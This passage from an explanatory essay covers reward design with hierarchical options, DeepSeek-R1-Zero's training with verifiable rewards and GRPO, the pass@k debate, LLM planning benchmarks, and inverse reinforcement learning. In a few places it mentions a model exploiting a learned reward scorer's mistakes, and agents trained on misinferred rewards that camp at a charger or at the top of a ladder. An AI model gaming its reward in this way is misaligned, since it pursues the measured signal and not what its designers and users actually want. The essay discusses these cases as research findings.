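When β is near 0, the current routine continues, and when β is near 1, a new one begins. The researchers trained the metacontroller to improve the pretrained network's predictions of the recorded actions, with a penalty that limited how much information the metacontroller could pass on. During training, the metacontroller received the whole recording, including later steps. Without any labels, it learned to switch routines almost exactly when the recorded agent moved to its next subgoal.

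The researchers used reward only in the last stage, to train a new policy that chose the codes. They left the pretrained network and the switching mechanism unchanged, and the policy chose a new code only when the mechanism switched. This method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, achieved a high success rate on the new tasks in both environments.

They compared it with GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on reward, applied to the same pretrained network. When the network chose one action at a time, about one attempt in a million succeeded, and GRPO had learned nothing useful after a million attempts. The network kept reproducing sequences from the recordings instead of trying new combinations of subgoals. Choosing at random among four perfect routines would have produced the right sequence of six about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

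Longer steps helped the agent learn as well as explore. Another version of the metacontroller, which chose a new code at every step, also succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve with training. When the agent made fewer choices, it could more easily learn which ones had led to the reward. Nachum and colleagues had mostly not found this benefit to learning.

The researchers also trained the pretrained network and the metacontroller together. In most settings, the metacontroller then switched only once, at the start, and learned one long policy. This training used no reward, so reward isn't the only cause of collapse. Training on prediction can also fail to determine how to divide behaviour into parts.

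The successful method fits Shah's division of labour, since pretraining supplied the routines and reward selected their order. But the simplest version of his plan, pretraining a model and then rewarding its outputs, failed on these tasks because reward can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. The successful method worked because its designers had built in a mechanism for switching between routines, which is close to the kind of inductive bias Xuan recommended.

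The recordings were also highly structured, because they came from agents that already pursued one subgoal after another. The four-legged agents had learned from reward, with extra hints about which way to go. The learned routines were not very reliable on their own. When the researchers started a "go to blue" routine partway through an attempt, the share of robots that reached blue rose only from 23% to 36%. Kobayashi and colleagues describe their environments as simple and leave language models to future work.

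### One reward for what to do, another for how

Suppose a designer already has a good set of options. She may care about which option the robot chooses as well as how it carries out that option. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, give her a separate reward for each:

- The high-level reward depends on the previous option, the current state and the next option.
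- The low-level reward depends on the state, the current option and the action.

They prove that these rewards can express preferences that no reward based only on the state and action can. Suppose two options end in the same state, and the designer wants the robot to act differently after each. An ordinary Markov reward can't express this, for the same reason as in the two corridors. If "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" are options, the manager can now give a high-level reward of 1 for choosing the same option twice.

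Adding the previous option to the state would also work, as it did in the corridors. The high-level reward can depend on only one previous option. Suppose the robot collects a signature, charges its battery and then delivers the parcel. When it chooses to deliver, the previous option is "charge", so the reward can't depend on whether it collected the signature unless the state records that.

Qian and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. They wrote some rewards by hand, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote code for others from English descriptions. In the table, a "single reward" depends only on the state and action. The figures show how many of the trained agents followed the preferred order perfectly. For GPT-4o's rewards, they include only agents that completed the task.

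| Preferred order | GPT-4o, single reward | GPT-4o, two rewards | By hand, single reward | By hand, two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all rescue supplies of one type before starting on the other | 12.5% | 76.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Chop salad ingredients in a set order | 10% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

In the salad task, a single reward was enough in principle, and the researchers' version worked every time. But only one of GPT-4o's versions did, because the code had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. The preference was much easier to write down with options such as "chop onion". Abel and Ho also distinguished between what a description can express and how easy it is to use.

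In the other two tasks, GPT-4o often wrote code that referred to the type of object the agent had last delivered, although no such variable existed. If the researchers had added that variable to the state, a single reward could have expressed both preferences. They didn't test that version, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy itself and how much came from the single reward's lack of that variable.

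Two of the tasks also included a preference about how to carry out the options. In the rescue task, the agent was supposed to avoid dangerous areas while carrying supplies. Single rewards did about as well as two rewards because the state shows whether the agent is carrying anything. Options made more difference in the apple and egg task, where the agent was supposed to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The state alone doesn't show what the agent is on its way to do. GPT-4o's single rewards penalised being near the stool only at the moment the agent picked up or put down an object. The researchers' own single reward made the agent avoid the stool all the time, which was more than the instruction required.

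Thirty participants watched videos from the rescue and salad tasks and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated agents with two rewards higher than agents with a single reward. The average scores were 4.76 and 2.42 for the preferred order of deliveries, and 4.47 and 1.70 for the order of chopping.

These results show that the reward formalism can still work, since both rewards are numbers that standard algorithms can maximise. But the results also support much of Xuan's point, because the designers supplied the options and found it easier to state what they wanted once they could refer to subtasks. Qian and colleagues justify their method partly by observing that people rarely think of a task as one undivided goal.

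A reward for doing things in a certain order also doesn't include the reason for that order. Suppose the manager rewards the robot for collecting a signature before it goes to the lab, because the lab requires one. If the lab drops the rule, an assistant who knows the reason will stop collecting signatures, but the robot will continue until somebody changes its reward. A robot that plans as Sutton and colleagues propose could stop by itself once it learns that the lab accepts parcels without signatures, if it values signatures only because they make deliveries possible.

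## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by checking answers

AlphaStar learned from human games before it received any reward, and the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward alone, could only push boxes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using a very simple reward to train a much broader learner, DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it any worked solutions during this training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it checked its own work.

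### A reward that a program can compute

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. They rewarded correct answers and use of the tags, with equal weight. A program checked answers to mathematical problems against the known answers, and checked the model's code for programming problems by running it on a set of tests. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards, and reinforcement learning with them is called RLVR.

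Apart from the tags, the reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of training the model on human-written answers, because its researchers suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better methods. They also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, since the model might have learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

### One group of answers

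The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced as a cheaper alternative to methods that need a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question. DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers each time, and the program gave each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

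Suppose all 16 answers use the tags, four of them are correct, and each part of the reward is worth 1. The correct answers get a reward of 2 and the others get 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then adjusts the network to make the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. For each answer, the program divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training aims to maximize the average of these products. To prevent sudden changes, GRPO limits the gain from changing an answer's probability. With a limit of 20%, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain. GRPO also slightly penalizes drift from an earlier version of the model.

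The format reward made no difference in this group because every answer earned it. If only one of the 16 answers had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If none had been correct, all the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is why it failed on Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks.

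The advantage also applies to the whole text, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Over many questions this should even out, because unhelpful detours also appear in wrong answers. DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step, with 16 answers to each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

### Longer answers and second thoughts

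During training, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

The answers also grew to thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation, which is plausible for most of the training. But the sharp rise in both length and accuracy at step 8,200 has a simpler explanation, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at that step, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

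In these longer answers, the model more often checked its results, went back to an earlier step or tried another method. In the best-known example, an intermediate version was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "wait" three times, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. The model's use of "wait" in such passages increased suddenly at one stage of training.

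Training did not reward checking directly. Checking became more common because catching a mistake makes the final answer more likely to be correct. The Sokoban agent learned to walk in circles for a similar reason.

The simple reward also had side effects. It did not measure readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but a reader who wants to follow the reasoning would accept that loss.

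### Pass@k and the case against new abilities

DeepSeek-V3 Base could already solve some AIME problems before this training. Reward may have taught it new ways to reason, or it may only have made the model do more reliably what it could already do now and then. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

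pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

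Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest original model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a training run of their own, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

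They concluded that reward made the models better at finding reasoning they could already produce, without adding fundamentally new reasoning. But distillation, in which a model learns from texts written by a stronger model, raised pass@k for every k tested.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME problems it rarely solved, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model did so for four of six. The programming results were similar, and guessing rarely produces a program that passes all its tests.

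A more basic difficulty is that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Whether a model "already had" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts one allows, and the number that matters depends on the use. If a program can check the answers, someone can run the original model 64 times and keep an answer that passes. When nobody can check them, one correct answer among 63 wrong ones is of little help, and raising the success rate from 5% to 90% makes a useless system useful.

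### What longer training adds

Much of the effect of short reward training may come from teaching a model to present its answers properly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Most of the gain from short training came from better answer layout, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

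NVIDIA's researchers had tried much longer training in a project called ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a company report on this approach, describes training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Single-attempt scores (pass@1) rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't refute the argument made by Yue and colleagues, who had never denied that pass@1 improves.

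*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models with many more attempts. Several members of the team worked at NVIDIA. The Xuan cited here is Weihao Xuan, not Tan Zhi Xuan.

| Task | Attempts per question | Before ProRL | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
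| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved in the same number of attempts, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. So reward training did extend what the model could solve, but only in a few places.

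However, besides pretraining, the starting model in this comparison had also learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned from reward. So some of what ProRL's model could do before its own reward training came from the reward training of another model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) argues that the fall in pass@k is a poor measure of what reward can teach. Suppose training samples eight answers to a problem and one is correct. If the true success rate is about 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on this problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's experiment, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems, while pass@256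 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of failures because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. A method that penalises wrong answers without subtracting that average can still make them less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

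This is a good reply to the claim that reward can't add anything, but it doesn't refute the finding that standard training mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. The main comparisons also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while DeepSeek-V3 Base has 671 billion. So we can't tell from them how much of R1-Zero's reasoning DeepSeek-V3 Base could have produced in a few hundred attempts.

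### Why one model improved and another did not

If reward mostly strengthens what a model can already do, its effect should depend on the starting model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

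They gave the same reward training to two pretrained models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' texts:

- checking intermediate results
- backtracking after an error
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before training. To test whether the habits caused the difference in how much the models improved, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of written solutions that contained them. Llama then improved under reward about as much as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they used the habits. Meaningless placeholder text of the same length did not help, so the improvement depended on the habits and not just on writing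 more.

The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that they had selected for containing more of these habits and rewritten to emphasize them. Llama again caught up with Qwen. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that pretraining affects what a model can learn from reward, because the researchers changed the text and kept the reward the same.

It also supports part of Xuan's argument. Xuan expected reward training to need some bias towards the right structure, and Llama did need one. But the bias came from ordinary text, as in Shah's plan, and nobody had to build rules into the network.

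When Llama had learned all four habits, training with reward made checking and backtracking more common but made setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. Models that had learned only backtracking and either setting subgoals or working backwards kept both habits. Countdown uses only a handful of numbers, which gives a player little reason to set subgoals, so the decline may be due more to the game than to reward. Still, an agent that can divide a problem into parts won't necessarily keep doing so if something simpler earns the same reward.

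*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more hierarchy in longer mathematical solutions. It separates planning from execution by identifying phrases that guide the argument, which it calls strategic grams. A phrase like "let's try another way" would count. The paper groups phrases with similar meanings and keeps the groups that recur often across solutions. Everything else, including calculations and formatting, counts as execution.

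They describe two phases of training. At first the model improved mainly by carrying out individual steps more accurately, and later by using a wider range of strategies and using them better. GRPO had no separate reward for strategy, so if this account is right, a single reward for the final answer improved first the model's execution of steps and then its strategy.

Phrases are weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban agent's stored plans, though, because a model can write that it will try another way and then repeat the same mistake. Counting phrases shows only that the text is organised like a plan, whereas Bush and colleagues found that editing the agent's plan changed its behaviour.

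### Planning problems with the names removed

Classical planning is a more direct test of planning and logic. Each problem lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with exact rules for when an action is possible and what it changes. In Blocksworld, for example, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program can check every step of a proposed plan.

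Early language models did badly on these problems, especially when researchers disguised the names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) replaced "pickup" with "attack" and "unstack" with "feast". The rules stayed the same, so a system that reasoned from them should have done equally well. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of such tests, reported that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random ones. Both papers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning.

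Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks or plans of more than 1,000 steps. The table shows how many problems each model solved, with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three symbolic planners, for comparison.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
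|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it may have remembered methods from its training data. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised. Memory of particular domains therefore doesn't explain most of its success.

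The models remain less dependable than a planner in some simple domains. In Miconic, a lift has to take passengers to their floors, and fetching and delivering them one at a time works for any number of people. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 of these problems and Gemini solved 36. Gemini probably had a working routine and made a slip while writing out a long plan. Those nine failures matter if logical behaviour means following a rule in every case. The planner also typically needs only seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of chips. The test accepted any valid plan, so it did not measure the ability to find the shortest one.

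Gemini still avoids one limitation of the Sokoban agent, which could not have used its skill with boxes to schedule deliveries. Working from written descriptions, Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and 30 of the 45 delivery problems. The planner solved 22 and 33, respectively.

Language models can also plan without writing the plan down. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, it represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model chose the earlier words to fit the new ending, much as the Sokoban agent worked out steps to fit a new destination when its routes were edited. Pretraining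 alone could have encouraged this, since a network predicts a poem better if it anticipates the rhyme.

### Dividing the credit

Developers have released newer models since Corrêa and colleagues ran their tests, so the scores probably understate how well the best systems of late 2026 can plan. But we could not tell even from a perfect score how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from reward.

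OpenAI's models improved from solving none of the problems with GPT-3.5 to solving 205 with GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused the last and largest jump, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. But GPT-5 may also differ from GPT-4.1 in size, data and much else, and outsiders can't test its pretrained version separately. DeepSeek's experiment is more informative because it measured the same model before and after reward training, which raised the model's AIME accuracy by 62 percentage points. The same reward would not have improved a network that had never learned to write, because all 16 answers in every group would have failed.

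The two contributions therefore can't be divided into separate shares of the result. An office robot with a map but no battery delivers no parcels, and one with a battery but no map delivers very few, so it makes no sense to ask how many deliveries are due to the map. One can only ask how much a better map or a bigger battery would help a particular robot. Gandhi and colleagues answered this kind of question for Llama.

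Pretraining and post-training also overlap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of DeepSeek's report, states that the web pages used in pretraining included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those models had been post-trained, so some of the abilities DeepSeek-V3 Base learned by predicting text may have come indirectly from OpenAI's use of reward. The same report says the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reward could select the good ones. This is close to the division of labour Shah proposed four years earlier.

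DeepSeek applied this method at scale only to tasks where a program could check the answer. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-made examples and limited reward training to a few hundred steps, because it had no reward it trusted for longer training. Most of what people want from an assistant is, like writing, something a program can't check.

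## Inferring values from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and its rivals

No program can check whether an assistant cleared a desk the way its owner wanted. But people's behaviour shows what they want, and a machine that watched it closely enough might infer a reward function from it. In 2021, Shah proposed avoiding this explicit reward learning, and Xuan's criticisms of reward apply most directly to it.

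The basic method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A machine that simply copied the behaviour would also copy things that make no sense elsewhere. If a courier takes the stairs because the lift is broken, a robot that copies her will take the stairs in every building, while one that has worked out that she wants to deliver parcels quickly will take a lift that works.

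Early versions of IRL assumed that people choose perfectly. Most later ones allow for random mistakes. In the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose a woman means to leave work at six but loses track of time and leaves at seven on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, a machine using this model infers that leaving at seven is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than leaving at six. Further observation makes the machine more certain of this, because her mistakes all go in the same direction and so don't average out.

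In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside the person instead of only watching. Both receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the person knows at first. The machine can therefore earn more reward by learning about θ before it acts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces assistance games to papers from 2014 and 2016.

For example, suppose a machine is 90% sure that a colleague wants a pile of papers shredded. Shredding is worth 10 if the machine is right and −200 if it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Asking first subtracts 1 but avoids the mistake, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the machine asks. But to learn from her answer, or from anything else she does, the machine needs a model of how people with different values behave.

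### One slice of cake

Suppose Anna eats a slice of cake at an office party. At least three accounts fit what she did:

| Value of cake to Anna | How she chooses | How a machine should help |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Always takes the best option | Bring more cake |
| −1 | Always takes the worst option | Hide the cake |
| 0, like everything else | Acts by rote | It makes no difference |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule in the middle column a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, and an account fits a person if p(R) equals her policy. They assume that the machine already has her full policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would add no information.

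Even then, any reward function fits Anna's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly what she does. Without assumptions about her planner, the machine also can't rule out a large loss. For any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Anna's behaviour is a million bits long. No account can be much shorter, because combining its planner and reward reproduces the behaviour.

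The absurd accounts are barely longer. The rote account adds a line that sets every reward to zero. The account in which Anna is perfectly rational defines the reward as 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else, then adds a line that picks the action with the highest reward. Adding two minus signs to this gives the account in which she always does what she hates most.

A sensible account might be that Anna likes cake, is trying to eat less of it and gives in when she is tired. The account must also specify how strong each tendency is and how much of her behaviour comes from desire rather than error, a split that her behaviour alone doesn't determine. If these details take 500 more bits than an absurd account needs, the usual simplicity rule, which halves an account's probability for every extra bit, makes the sensible account 2⁵⁰⁰ times less likely. Reversing every value in the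 sensible account and adding a planner that reverses them back also gives an account of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express these small steps briefly. They only conjecture that a sensible account is much longer, and they support this by pointing to how much detail it would need. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently.

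Armstrong gave an informal version in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. In an introductory note, Shah pointed out that the proof is specific to this measure of simplicity, but he thought it suggested that the usual ways of keeping machine learning models simple would fail too.

One commenter objected that a little common sense rules out the absurd accounts. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he evidently wasn't pursuing what he hated most. Armstrong replied that any particular account is easy to reject, but a vast number remain, and giving enough examples to reject them all would amount to writing the reward function by hand. The commenter still expected a few natural assumptions to rule out most of the dangerous accounts.

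Another reply raised a problem with even the very mild assumption that people's actions serve their values better than random actions would. People may be making a disaster more likely in ways they don't yet understand, and a machine that relied on this assumption might infer that they want the disaster.

The theorem means that every successful method relies on some assumption about human error that behaviour alone can't confirm. This doesn't make IRL hopeless, and Armstrong himself wrote that he wanted to make it work.

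Examining the person's thought process might help, because different calculations can lead to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident.

An observer who could read the calculation and knew what each part stood for could tell the two apart. Bush and colleagues could identify the Sokoban agent's plans because they trained their probes on what the agent later did, but there is no similar record of what Alice really wants.

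### A means mistaken for an end

Even a person who makes no mistakes can mislead a machine about which things she values for their own sake. An observer makes this error if he decides that the office robot likes charging. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a Stanford lecture, describes it as a confusion of reward with value. The reward r of a state is what the agent gets there. Its value V also includes what the agent can expect to get later. An inferred reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

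r̂ = (1 − m)r + mV

where m, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Van Roy's example shows that a small m can be harmful, even though V is high only in states that lead to something good. The example has three states: one where the agent spends most of its time, an unpleasant one that is a means to an end, and the valuable end itself.

Suppose these are an office robot's waiting area, charger and delivery. A parcel request arrives after 98 steps on average. The robot then charges for one step, with a reward of −1, delivers the parcel for a reward of 200 and goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 199, or 1.99 per step. The robot could also stay at the charger forever and get −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

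If waiting has a value of 0, being at the charger with a parcel to deliver has a value of about 195, because the delivery is only one step away. With m = 2%, the inferred reward for charging is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 195 = 2.92. Under the inferred reward, the robot gets 2.92 per step by staying at the charger and only about 2.03 per step by making deliveries, so it never delivers another parcel. Any m above about 1.5% causes this.

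Van Roy presents a theorem that generalises the example. If the end is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough, a robot that maximises the inferred reward will get the worst possible true reward, however slight the conflation.

Machines can make this error when they learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. But people will prefer a clip of a robot walking towards a treasure to one of it walking away, even if neither clip shows the robot reaching the treasure. The machine then assigns reward to the approach itself.

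Something similar happened in an early experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Van Roy and Henrik Marklund proposed adding the value of the last state to each clip's total reward. The machine can then infer that someone prefers the approach because of the treasure still to come. Reward can therefore express the distinction between means and ends, as it did in Sutton and colleagues' subtasks, but a designer has to include that distinction in the model of how people choose.

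### People who plan only so far

Xuan's own method uses a different model of the person. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which infers people's goals by treating them as limited planners. Xuan and colleagues had already modelled such planners before the exchange with Shah.

Suppose a colleague wants paper from a locked storeroom, and the key is at reception in the opposite direction. She takes five steps towards the storeroom before she remembers the key. Each wrong step adds two steps to her trip, because she has to walk back. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, she would take a wrong step with probability 0.12 and five in a row with probability 0.00002. If she were going to the kitchen next to the storeroom, the same five steps would have a probability of 0.53. A machine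 that started with equal odds on the two goals would now put the odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the kitchen.

Now suppose the machine allows a 20% chance that she didn't plan far enough ahead to think of the key. The probability of five steps towards the storeroom rises to about 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.11, so the kitchen is only five times as likely as the paper. When she turns round and heads for reception, the paper quickly becomes the better explanation.

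The algorithm keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step well. It extends a plan only when the person's behaviour goes beyond the part already worked out, which saves a lot of computation.

This approach doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people are trying to reach their goals and fail only when they don't search far enough. That rules out the colleague who perversely avoids whatever she wants. The assumption is reasonable for a forgotten key, but it is less useful for understanding someone who stays late every day or is tempted by cake.

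The designer also has to describe the environment and its rules. Later work relaxed the need for a fixed list of goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a person spells a word by stacking lettered blocks. When the machine sees an "i" on top of an "n", it proposes words such as "pink", then keeps or drops them as the person adds more blocks. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) infers goals from descriptions in words, but it returns to the Boltzmann model, which the paper acknowledges covers only unsystematic errors.

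### Goals as patterns and programs

Another way to add structure is to restrict the form of the goal. In 2020 Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Language Inference for Reward Learning*, represented goals as regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of patterns in text. Each thing the agent does becomes a letter, so a whole attempt becomes a string. In one of their games, the agent collects wood (W) or iron (I), makes a tool at a crafting station (S) and then collects gems (G). The goal "make a tool, then collect at least one gem" is

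(WI|II)SGG*

The bar means "or", and the star means "zero or more times". The expression accepts both WISG and IISGG. Like the temporal formulas for promises, it can specify the order of events.

The machine receives examples of success and failure, then searches for the simplest expression that accepts all the successes and rejects all the failures. Fu and colleagues tested this method on five goals in each of two simple games, with 6, 10 or 14 examples, half of them failures. They trained on one layout and tested on others with different objects. On most goals, the method identified successful attempts better than two neural networks without this structure. On more than half of the goals, the networks did no better than the method even with twice as many examples.

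The method also did better in the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents put three onions in a pot and serve the dish. Some of the successful examples were clumsy, with an extra onion or a dish fetched too early.

Favouring simplicity did lead to a useful goal in these experiments, although it fails in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It worked here because someone had labelled every example as a success or a failure, so the machine never had to infer whether a demonstrator was failing on purpose or trying to do the opposite. The experiments support Xuan's view that a bias towards structure helps a learner generalise from few examples. But people supplied the machine's basic symbols, as they did for the robots that learned from formulas.

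Programs can describe still more. In 2025 Guy Davidson and colleagues collected games that people had invented and wrote each one as a program that computes a score from what the player does. Such a program can combine conditions and specify when they must hold. The researchers also built a model that generates new games, and human judges couldn't tell some of them from games people had invented. The work shows that programs can capture goals people make up, though the model invented goals instead of inferring them from someone's behaviour.

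### Preferences or roles

Xuan later went further and questioned whether a system should be inferring preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise four common assumptions (Zhi-Xuan is the name under which Xuan publishes):

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility.
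- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Some of their objections concern errors like those of the woman who leaves work late, or values that a person can't rank against each other. Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, often using concepts such as "cruel" or "dishonest" that both describe and judge an action.

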